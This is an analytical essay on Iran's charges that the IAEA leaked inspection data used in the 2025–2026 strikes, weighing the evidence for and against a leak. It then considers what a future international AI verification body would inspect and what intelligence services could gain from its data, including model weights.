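The best-supported breach of the agency's confidentiality in this dispute was by Iran. In November 2024 the Board of Governors asked Grossi for a full assessment of whether Iran had hidden nuclear material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). In paragraph 60 the agency wrote that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

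According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, the papers Iran obtained included questions that inspectors planned to ask at future inspections. A government that has read the questions can agree on its answers and clear out a building before inspectors arrive. The agency called this a serious concern and said it could undermine its work in Iran. Albright and his co-authors, who want the Board to take a harder line on Iran, point out that the agency did not explain how Iran got the papers.

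Iran replied within days, in a note of 3 June. In paragraph 27, it called the agency's wording slanderous and complained that the agency had presented no proof or document. It demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation and said it would keep raising the matter until it did. Grossi repeated the charge at a press conference on 9 June. He said the agency had established "with all clarity" that its documents had been in the hands of Iranian authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. He said the matter dated back a few years.

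Three years earlier, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, a Wall Street Journal article (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), described papers showing that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, for example by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". Israeli agents had taken the papers from an archive in Tehran in 2018. According to Crisis Group (2022), a conflict research organisation, Israel published a set of them a few days after the article appeared, and its prime minister, Naftali Bennett, said that Iran had stolen the documents from the agency.

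Israel's evidence calls for caution, since Israel chose which papers to show and wanted the world to distrust Iran. The IAEA's finding may not be fully independent of Israel's. Albright and his co-authors write that the agency has the whole Iranian archive, so it could have found its evidence there. But the agency can check whether a report is its own by comparing the copy with the original in its files. Grossi's remark about a few years fits poorly with 2004 to 2006. Either Iran obtained agency documents a second time, or Grossi was referring to when the agency found out.

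Nobody has said publicly who leaked the papers. An employee may have copied them, a government on the Board may have passed them on, or they may have been taken through the tampering with inspectors' phones and laptops that diplomats suspected in 2011. The IAEA has published none of its evidence, so outsiders have to take its word, as they would Iran's. But the agency has more to lose by admitting a leak, because doing so also shows every other member state that its confidential papers can get out.

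### The papers of June 2025

Iran's note of 3 June 2025, which has 41 numbered paragraphs of complaint and several pages of conclusions, does not accuse the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to anybody. It objects to the information the agency received. Iran wrote that the agency's main findings rested on forged documents from Israel, a country that stays outside the non-proliferation treaty, sabotages Iranian plants and murders Iranian scientists. It also said that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium traces that inspectors found at two of the four places, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA knew of this explanation and did not accept it. Grossi has said that the agency did not simply accept Israel's documents but made its own checks, according to The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper.

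Iran could reasonably have objected, but did not, that the IAEA's official reporting gave Israel feedback on its intelligence. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named Turquzabad in a speech at the UN as a secret nuclear warehouse. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found man-made uranium particles, and the agency reported this to its Board. Israel therefore learned that its tip had been right from an official report, not a leak. UNMOVIC's one-way rule was meant to withhold this kind of feedback.

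Within a week of the note, Iran began making a much more serious accusation. Its intelligence ministry announced that it had taken a huge collection of secret papers from Israel, on nuclear sites, nuclear research and Israel's dealings with American and European institutions. The semi-official Fars news agency quoted unnamed sources as saying that the papers proved "complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel" and that Israel had secretly received Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA. Fars also claimed that Grossi had followed Israel's orders.

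On 12 June Iranian state media published the first images of documents that they said showed collusion between Israel and the IAEA, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Iran International is based in London and opposes the government in Tehran. The two outlets that looked at the contents are both Israeli. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found mostly the private correspondence of Merav Zafary-Odiz, who had represented Israel at the agency. In one exchange with an American academic about a 2020 panel at the University of Washington, she wrote that she was uncomfortable sitting next to someone who would talk about Israel's nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post mentions letters and emails between her and Grossi to arrange routine consultations, and public records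 of his visits to Israel. It suggested that her emails might have been hacked.

Neither outlet found a confidential Iranian letter among the papers, which would be needed to support the charge. Both outlets have an Israeli readership and no wish to help Tehran, but Iran could easily have refuted them by publishing one such letter. Its intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, promised only to reveal soon how the papers had reached Iran. Letters between Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and an Israeli envoy are not suspicious by themselves, since Israel is a member of the agency and Grossi was visiting Tehran in the same period.

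Iran may have meant the papers for the Board as much as for the public. The Board met that week to decide whether Iran had broken its obligations. The Jerusalem Post thought Tehran was trying to discredit Grossi before the vote, which seems likely, although Iran was also genuinely angry at him. The Board adopted its resolution on 12 June, the day the images came out, and Israel attacked the next morning. In the resolution, the governors regretted that Iran had cleaned up sites and had repeatedly failed to explain the uranium particles credibly (IAEA, 2025). It was the first time in twenty years that they had found Iran in breach.

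### Accusations since the strikes

On 19 June Esmaeil Baqaei, the spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, told Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression". *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*, by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, reports that Baqaei was reacting to an interview in which Grossi had said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a bomb. Baqaei said the statement came too late. He argued that the agency had used its report to hide this fact, that Western governments had based a resolution on the report, and that Israel had used the resolution as its pretext.

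This accusation does not concern leaked secrets, because the Board saw the report lawfully and the resolution was public. It is also only partly right about the report, which stated that the agency had found no credible indication of a current weapons programme. Iran quoted that sentence in its own note two weeks before Baqaei complained. Netanyahu said on the day of the attack that he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024, so the Board's vote cannot have caused the attack, though it may have made it easier to justify.

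In Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), a blog post written just before the war, a retired member of the agency's inspection department said Iran's accusations that the department was biased were unjustified. But he thought Iran might be right that Grossi had gone beyond his mandate by publicly voicing concern about its stock of highly enriched uranium, since no rule forbade the stock. He also noted that Iran accepts no American inspectors. Iran had already excluded some British, French and German inspectors too, saying it could not fully trust nationals of those countries. It presented this as a response to their governments' conduct on the Board and did not accuse any of the inspectors of spying. Iran's veto covers only the inspectors who travel there, so Iran cannot use it to control who reads their findings in Vienna.

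In November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more specific claim, that only the IAEA had known about the first site Israel struck in June. If true, this would narrow the list of possible sources much more than any earlier charge. He cannot have meant the Natanz plant, which Israel hit on the first day, because an Iranian opposition group had revealed its existence in 2002. Whichever site he meant, the Iranians who built and guarded it also knew of it. Even if Iran had told only the IAEA about the site, Eslami could not know whether Israel had discovered it independently.

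On 8 September 2026 Iran made a broader and vaguer charge. It said that breaches of confidentiality at the agency had exposed sensitive information, which saboteurs later used against nuclear sites under inspection. The summary in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA, does not identify the information, the sites or the saboteurs. The Board voted on Iran again the next day.

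Two months later Eslami accused Grossi personally. On 5 November 2026 he told the Russian broadcaster RT that the Director General had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was relaying information to them. The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), from the Cuban state news agency Prensa Latina. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, gives his argument in more detail. Eslami held that disclosing what the agency learned through monitoring abused the authority that states had given it. But the only support in the article is the timing of the June 2025 resolution and Iran's general distrust of Grossi. Eslami did not say what Grossi had passed on, or when.

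He was speaking about American threats to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. That site is a poor example for his case because the agency had never inspected it and so had no inspection data from it to leak. On 10 September Grossi had said that inspectors had still not been able to enter it, according to *Tehran* (2026), from the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News. The agency knew of recent activity there from satellite images, and a research centre in Washington had published its own analysis of such images.

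### How the inspections broke down

The IAEA stated that its inspectors had last verified more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, a few days before the war began on 13 June 2025. JNS, a pro-Israel news agency, put the amount at 440.9 kilograms and reported that the IAEA considers this potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors stayed in Iran during the fighting but could not visit the nuclear sites, and the agency withdrew them around the end of June.

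On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could return only with the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, and only once Iran considered its sites and scientists safe. Iran's old charge that inspectors endangered its scientists had helped shape the second condition. The hardline Tehran newspaper Kayhan went further, calling for Grossi to be tried and executed as an Israeli spy. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him.

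For the first two months the agency had no access to any nuclear site except the power reactor at Bushehr, as the IAEA told its Board in September. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran promised to report on the bombed sites and the material in them. But later that month UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal came back into force, at the demand of Britain, France and Germany. On 20 October Ali Larijani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had cancelled the Cairo agreement.

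Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited many of the plants undamaged in the war (IAEA 2025). They had still not visited the bombed sites, which the agency most needed to inspect. Iran had not delivered its report on those sites, although the agency had reminded it on 7 November that its safeguards agreement required one without delay. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression, the American newspaper Newsday reported. By then inspectors had visited every undamaged plant at least once since the war, except a power station still under construction.

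The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the agency reported that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, quotes the agency as saying it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" there. Iran's position had some logic, since a precise account of where the surviving uranium lay would also have identified targets for attack. Even if every inspector kept silent, the agency would have had to tell its Board, on which the United States sits. The agency answered that the safeguards agreement makes no exception for war, and that the longer nobody checked the material, the harder it would be to rule out that Iran had moved some of it to a weapons programme.

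On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. The resolution, proposed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, urged Iran to put matters right urgently and passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Mohsen Rezaei, by then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, called it illegal and warned that it would drive some countries out of the non-proliferation treaty, according to *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Baqaei said that Grossi had made the agency a link in a chain from technical reports to political justification and then to war.

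In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Grossi asked the Board's members to help arrange the return of inspectors. The Iranian daily Tehran Times reported in *IRGC adviser says IAEA chief is serving Israeli interests* that Mohammad Reza Naghdi, a general who advises the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, answered that Grossi was "merely serving the Zionists" and would face the consequences. On 29 November Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat of attack while it refused to condemn the attacks.

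## How can one tell whether an attack drew on inspection data?

A bomb that hits the right room shows that the attacker knew where to aim, but not where the information came from. Iranian officials usually ignore this distinction and argue that, because inspectors knew a site and Israel attacked it, the inspectors must have helped. To judge such a claim, one has to compare how likely the attack would have been with and without a leak.

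Israel belongs to the IAEA and lawfully receives its reports, so the dispute is about whether its planners had anything more.

### What would count as evidence

If an attack relied on facts that only the inspectors held, that would be strong evidence that it drew on inspection data, and a mistake that only they had made would be stronger evidence. Suppose the inspectors' plan of a factory wrongly puts the laboratory in the east wing, and bombs meant for the laboratory fall there. This would be hard to explain as coincidence, because two people working independently seldom make the same mistake, though they can easily discover the same fact. An inspected state could even test for leaks by giving the inspectors a trivial detail that it tells nobody else and waiting to see where it turns up. In practice, though, the inspected state always knows the facts that the inspectors hold about a site,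 because its own people built the site and work there, and they could also be the source.

The timing of an attack is often weak evidence that it drew on inspection data. Inspectors visited Iran so often before the war that an attack on almost any date would have fallen close to a visit. Eslami has pointed out that inspectors were due at one of the sites on the morning Israel attacked, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility*. He probably meant a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the agency on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Israel had been preparing its attack for months, and an attacker who knew the inspectors' schedule would have had some reason to pick another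 morning. Timing would be stronger evidence if an attacker hit equipment the day after Iran moved it, when inspectors had just recorded the move.

A document is useful evidence if someone can trace it to the inspection body's files, as the IAEA could by comparing the papers it says Iran obtained with its own originals. This proves that the document leaked, but not that anyone used it to plan an attack. An insider's testimony is most useful when other people can check its details. The best evidence is usually an admission by the government that received the data, because governments gain little by admitting to espionage. However, they choose how much to admit, as the United States did in January 1999.

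| Evidence | UNSCOM and the strikes of December 1998 | The IAEA and the attacks on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only the inspectors held | Some, in folders on particular buildings, but American officials had helped to plan the inspections | Eslami claims this for one plant |
| Timing | Of little use, since Washington had planned the strikes anyway | Several coincidences |
| Documents | The Washington Post described some but did not print them | Iran published papers in June 2025; Israeli outlets found no leaked Iranian secret in them |
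| Insider's testimony | Ritter by name, and several unnamed officials | None |
| Admission | Washington confirmed the scanner operation and said it had yielded details of possible targets | None |

In the UNSCOM case, the evidence is weakest on whether the bombing drew on the inspection files. Arkin's unnamed officers said that planners had worked from the inspection folders, but no public document connects a particular bomb with a particular folder. Iran's case is weaker because even the leak is unproven. No witness or traceable document shows that its secrets left the agency without permission.

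### How else an attacker could have known

American aircraft dropped twelve heavy penetrating bombs on Fordow, the enrichment plant under a mountain, on 22 June 2025. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso laid plans of the plant that Israel had captured over commercial satellite images. The bombs had made two groups of holes, one at the ventilation shaft and one at a small structure directly above the south end of the centrifuge hall. Workers had installed that structure in late 2009 and soon covered it with earth, but old images show it. A private institute could therefore explain the aiming points without any inspector's help, though explaining them after an attack is easier than choosing them beforehand.

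Western intelligence had found the Fordow plant before Iran declared it to the IAEA in a letter of 21 September 2009 (IAEA 2009), so inspectors did not lead the West to it either.

Israeli agents took an archive from Tehran in 2018 that Netanyahu said held half a ton of documents from Iran's programme, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. The captured plans date from Iran's weapons project of the early 2000s. In October 2024 Israel bombed a building at the Parchin military complex that the same project had used (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Taleghan 2*, 2024). The archive is a natural explanation for that choice of target, but it cannot explain attacks on workshops that Iran set up after 2018.

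For newer sites, human sources are a better explanation. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) discuss Iranian judicial and intelligence documents, obtained by hackers, about a 2020 fire at a workshop of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran alleged in them that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had hired nine Iranians, given them the workshop's blueprint, and offered to pay them to burn the building and film the result. In 2025 Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, on charges of spying for Israel and helping it to assassinate another scientist, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Targeted Top Iranian Leaders by Tracing their Bodyguards’ Phones*. A confession or conviction in such a trial may be weak evidence, but in that case the Iranian state itself blamed an Iranian insider for the kind of killing that other officials blame on the IAEA.

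As the title of that article indicates, Israel also tracked bodyguards' phones to find the people they protected. Finding where an Iranian general was sleeping did not require information from inspectors.

Iranian officials continued to admit in 2026 that their state is penetrated. Araghchi, the foreign minister, said in a July interview that Israel had known about the leadership's meetings on 28 February, the day it killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, because of an information breach. Israel National News translates him as saying that the breach "likely still exists". Iran International's *Araghchi interview draws fire from Iran hardliners* (2026) gives a slightly softer version, that the security gaps had probably not been fully resolved. On 29 November the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered intelligence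 reforms after incidents that exposed significant gaps, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*. These statements deserve weight because they embarrass the people who made them, and hardliners attacked Araghchi for disclosing sensitive information.

Attackers can also learn which site worries inspectors most from the reports that the IAEA sends to its members, without recruiting an inspector. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, the agency sent out a confidential report that singled out Isfahan because of the new enrichment plant and the near-bomb-grade uranium that Iran had stored there. Journalists reported the main points the same day, for example in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026).

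Another check is whether the attacker also hit sites that inspectors had never visited. In June 2025 Israel struck the Lavisan 2 campus in Tehran, where the successor to Iran's old weapons project had its first headquarters, and the successor's newer headquarters nearby. Albright and Faragasso note that the IAEA had visited neither. Israel could therefore identify target buildings without inspection data, though it may still have used such data for other targets.

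### A worked example

Eslami made the version of Iran's charge that is easiest to check at a conference in Tehran on 16 November 2025. He said that Israel first struck the plant that makes fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about it. Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025) reports that he also said Israel had hit the exact room that the agency had helped to equip for tests. He asked how anyone could strike so precisely without misusing the agency's information.

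A simple calculation shows what his argument needs. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before hearing about the strike, one puts the chance that somebody leaked the plant's details to Israel at 10%. Suppose also that Israel would have struck the plant with probability 0.9 if it had the leak, and 0.6 if it had only its other sources. Then

chance of a leak, given the strike = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

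Suppose there are a thousand such plants. A hundred have a leak, and Israel strikes 90 of them. The other 900 have no leak, and Israel strikes 540 of those. Only 90 of the 630 plants it strikes, or one in seven, have a leak. A strike therefore raises the probability of a leak only from 10% to about 14%, because Israel would probably have attacked even without one.

Now suppose that nobody outside the inspection system knew about the plant, so that Israel would have struck it without a leak only 5% of the time. Israel then strikes 45 of the 900 plants that had no leak, which brings the total to 135 strikes. Since 90 of those follow a leak, the chance that a given strike followed one rises to about 67%.

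The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 15% even in the second case. UNSCOM's history is a reason to start higher, although most of the problems there involved borrowed staff and equipment, which the IAEA uses much less. Whatever the starting probability, Eslami's argument depends on whether Israel could have known about the plant without the inspectors.

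Israel could have learned about the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant at Isfahan without leaked inspection data. An IAEA report of February 2014 named the plant as one of the places the agency's head of inspections had just visited (IAEA 2014). Iran Watch's *Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant (FPFP)* (2022), a public entry, gives the city, the plant's purpose and the year it opened, 2011. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the plant's work, including the weight of uranium in the fuel assemblies that Iran had recently made there. The Board released that report to the public on 11 June 2025, two days before Israel attacked. Russia also knew about the plant, since it had been sending partly finished fuel there.

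Israel also had an obvious reason to strike the building. According to Albright and Faragasso, it held 83% of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% in August 2023, though they do not know how much was left by June 2025. So the chance that Israel would have struck it without a leak may be higher than 0.6. If that chance was 0.8, the strike raises the estimated chance of a leak only from 10% to 11%.

Eslami also got a simple fact wrong when he said the plant was the first site struck, though the order of the attacks has little bearing on whether there was a leak. Grossi reported in his *Statement on the Situation in Iran* that Iranian authorities told the agency on the morning of 13 June that Natanz had been hit and Isfahan had not. Later that day, in *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, he reported that Iran was now informing him of attacks on Isfahan too. Albright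 and Faragasso date the first attack there to 14 June.

His claim about the test room is harder to dismiss, because the published reports do not describe rooms. The IAEA listed the fuel plant among four buildings damaged at Isfahan, and Albright and Faragasso judged the damage partial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike on the building would wreck any given room by luck one time in three. Without a leak, Israel would hit both the building and the room with probability 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, and the chance of a leak would rise to 33%. But Eslami chose the room after seeing the damage. In a building that inspectors visited regularly, he could probably have linked the agency to whichever room the bomb had destroyed, which brings the chance back towards 14%. Iran could help its case by publishing photographs of the room and a record of the agency's part in equipping it. Outsiders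 cannot check for themselves, because Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

The attack on a workshop in Isfahan that made centrifuges would have been a better example for Eslami, because it is stronger evidence of a leak than the attack on the fuel plant. Grossi reported the attack in the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) and said, "We know this facility well". The agency had once had cameras there. Albright and Faragasso, who study such sites professionally, could not identify the building in satellite images, and they could not find a similar workshop in Tehran that was also hit. Iran had moved equipment to the Isfahan workshop after the attack on Karaj in 2021, so the 2018 archive would not have helped Israel much. The inspectors therefore knew something that was hard to learn from public sources. Israel may still have learned it from an Iranian employee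 or by tracking the equipment, and an employee seems more likely given what Iranian officials say about infiltration.

### Why the agency can rarely prove its innocence

To clear itself, the IAEA would have to show that nobody with access to a fact had passed it on. Iran had accepted 124 inspectors as of May 2025, and analysts, laboratory staff and managers in Vienna also handle the results. Computer logs can show who opened a file, but not whom they talked to afterwards. The agency has promised Iran to keep the file secret, so it cannot publish it to show how little it contained. It also cannot argue that its files never leak, because it says Iran obtained its confidential papers.

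Only the attacker knows for certain, and it has no reason to reveal its sources. If Israel learned about a workshop from an engineer who still works for Iran's atomic energy organisation, it would want Tehran to suspect the inspectors instead. An Israeli denial would not be evidence either way.

The agency can answer specific charges. Grossi could rebut the claim about the Karaj cameras by showing journalists that that camera model transmitted nothing. The agency can sometimes show that it did not have the information. In November 2026 it told its members that it did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe the plant is in tunnels that the United States bombed in June 2025. If so, inspectors could not have given the attackers its position. But the agency can't use this defence for the sites it inspects most closely, and no defence works against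 a charge as vague as the one Iran made in September 2026.

By Eslami's reasoning, Israel could have accused the IAEA of leaking to Iran in June 2025, when Iran said it had obtained a trove of Israeli nuclear documents. According to Ynet, Grossi told reporters that the material seemed to concern Soreq, a research centre that the IAEA inspects. Iran's intelligence minister said the documents came from infiltration, which most people would find more plausible than a leak.

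### What an accuser gains

A government with something to hide benefits from accusing inspectors whether or not the accusation is true. The accusation gives it a reason to keep them out, casts doubt on their findings before the Board votes, and lets it blame foreigners for the failures of its own security services. Araghchi's critics attacked him for talking about the breach inside the state, a risk at home that officials avoid by blaming Grossi.

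If Iran would accuse the IAEA of leaking inspection data whether or not it had done so, the accusation should not change anyone's estimate of whether a leak occurred. The accusation could still be true. Iraq was hiding weapons material and had a motive to call UNSCOM's inspectors spies, but it turned out to be partly right.

An accuser's demands are a more useful guide. A government that feared a leak, and wanted inspections to continue, could demand an inquiry, limit who in Vienna saw its data, or keep more drawings at home, as its agreement allows. Eslami's conditions in 2026 were different. In January he said that the agency had to clarify its position on the attacks and that visits to bombed sites needed a special protocol, according to Newsmax's *Iran* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports him saying that the agency could not claim a right to inspect those sites until such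 rules were drafted and approved. By November he wanted the agency to condemn the attacks.

These steps address the grievance that Israel and the United States bombed sites under inspection and Grossi did not explicitly condemn them. They would not stop a leak. Iran's fear that lawful reports to the Board would expose its surviving uranium is a more serious reason to keep inspectors away, but that fear does not depend on a leak from the agency.

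## What would an AI verification body need to see, and what would a spy service gain from it?

No international organisation inspects AI companies or data centres, but several groups of researchers have worked out what one would have to check. Its inspectors would handle secrets that are easier to steal and use than those of a nuclear or chemical plant.

### What inspectors would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone. Their draft would ban large training runs worldwide, under a council whose first members would be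 the United States and China. They admit that the political will for it does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines more broadly how states could check almost any rule about AI models, data or code.

Both proposals start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. Under the draft treaty, states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a similar inventory, modelled on the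 lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. This inventory would also cover servers, networking and cooling systems.

The body would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in mid-2025, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator logs every job, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a secret training run. To check the log, inspectors may need the code and data for a job so they can repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust.

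Baker and colleagues would also attach devices to the cables between chips to copy the data, and add sensors to measure power use. During training, that data includes updates to the model's weights. Such a device does openly what American technicians reportedly did in secret with UNSCOM's relay stations, so both sides would have to trust whoever built it. Baker and colleagues want all parties to vet it, but they acknowledge that the security problems are unsolved.

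Inspectors would also need to see training records. Before a run in the permitted range, the developer would show the body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and could not take away any data or storage devices. But the body could ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It could then test the model for dangerous abilities in its own facilities or at a monitored data centre. Scher and Thiergart point out that testers must make sure they have the model the developer uses, so they need a way to identify the weights even if they never take a copy.

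Inspecting chips and records would not reveal a small project hidden from the inspectors, so the draft provides for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds search warrants for files and computers, and proposes that intelligence agencies look for secret projects as they once looked for secret weapons programmes. An AI verification body would therefore depend on spy services for tips, much as the IAEA does.

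Scher and colleagues would also have the body pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is the opposite of UNMOVIC's one-way rule. They think both powers would insist on checking compliance themselves, and they are probably right. But the two countries with the most to gain from inspection data would then get it through authorised sharing, without needing a leak. Under another article of the draft, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The two provisions conflict if a checkpoint counts as information, and a real treaty would have to settle which one prevails.

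### What each item is worth

Little public evidence shows how much intelligence services value AI secrets, so the lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

| Item | Who would want it | What they could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival states and companies, criminals | Run the model, remove its safeguards, adapt it to new tasks | Months to about two years while better models keep appearing; far longer under a ban on training |
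| Training code and methods | Rival developers and their governments | Train stronger models for less money | A year or more, until others publish or rediscover the methods |
| Test results on dangerous abilities | Rival governments, weapons programmes, terrorists | Learn how far a developer has got and which model is worth stealing or misusing | Weeks to months, until a newer model replaces the one tested |
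| Unpatched software flaws a model has found | Intelligence services, criminals | Break into computers that run the software | Until users install the repair, which can take days or years |
| Computing logs | Rival states and companies | See when a new model is coming and who uses the data centre | Months |
| Data-centre plans | Military planners, saboteurs, eavesdroppers | Pick aiming points, cut power or cooling, find a place for a hidden device | Years, often as long as the building stands |

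Training methods would be the hardest to protect from a dishonest inspector. Weights have to leave the building through a cable or on a storage device, but an inspector could memorize a useful change to a training recipe and write it down after leaving. The draft's ban on taking data away would not prevent this.

Testers find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, and a capable model may discover previously unknown flaws in software used around the world. These flaws belong to neither the inspected state nor the AI company, so the test records would list ways into other people's computers. A software company would want to hear about the flaws immediately so that it could repair them, whereas an intelligence service might prefer to keep them secret and use them.

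A software flaw can remain useful to attackers even after a patch is released. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA, which is far better at keeping secrets than a new international body would be. Microsoft had already patched the flaw that one of these tools exploited, but many users had not installed the patch. A month later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers.

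### The theft of a model

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, also called its parameters. Companies seldom publish how many their best models have, but one trillion is a reasonable figure for an example. If each parameter takes up one byte, the size of the model is

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits.

Copying the model's 8 × 10¹² bits takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second. Limiting the connection to 10 megabits per second would stretch the copy to more than nine days and give someone a fair chance of noticing. The model would also fit on a portable drive the size of a matchbox.

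The thief could then run the model on just 16 H100s. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.28 terabytes, which is enough for the whole model with some room to spare. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Under their draft, inspectors would monitor only larger clusters, so a stolen model of this size could run outside their view, although it would serve only a few users at a time.

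Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product, unlike someone who steals nuclear inspection data. The IAEA's files on Natanz would show a thief how many centrifuges Iran had and how it arranged them, but to enrich uranium the thief would still have to build the rotors, obtain the uranium and run the plant for months. Even after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s, Pakistan needed years of work and many foreign suppliers to make highly enriched uranium.

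Theft of model weights is also harder to detect. The IAEA can weigh a country's plutonium and find that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The owner may learn of the theft only when someone else uses the model, or may never learn of it.

Stolen weights lose value as developers release better models, and they don't give the thief the staff, data and computing power to build the next one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, stolen American weights would have saved China's best developer roughly half a year, and a country without a leading developer much more.

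Under the draft treaty, though, stolen weights would keep their value for much longer. The treaty would let existing models keep running in monitored data centres but ban training larger ones, so models from before the ban might remain among the best in the world for years. Their weights would be on the chips that inspectors monitor.

### Locations and people as targets

Some proposals for AI agreements allow states to use force against illegal AI projects. Scher and colleagues would permit sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. States could use these only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, only after trying measures such as sanctions. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include Israel's and America's attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Operation Desert Fox in Iraq, and both Iranian and Iraqi officials accused inspectors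 of spying.

The chip register would be a list of possible targets. Scher and colleagues want chips in a limited number of declared places partly because such places are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". They consider this an advantage because a government that knows its chips are exposed is less likely to cheat. A government that expects to keep the agreement might still worry, because the list would be just as useful in a war over something else, and other states would still have the locations if that government left the treaty.

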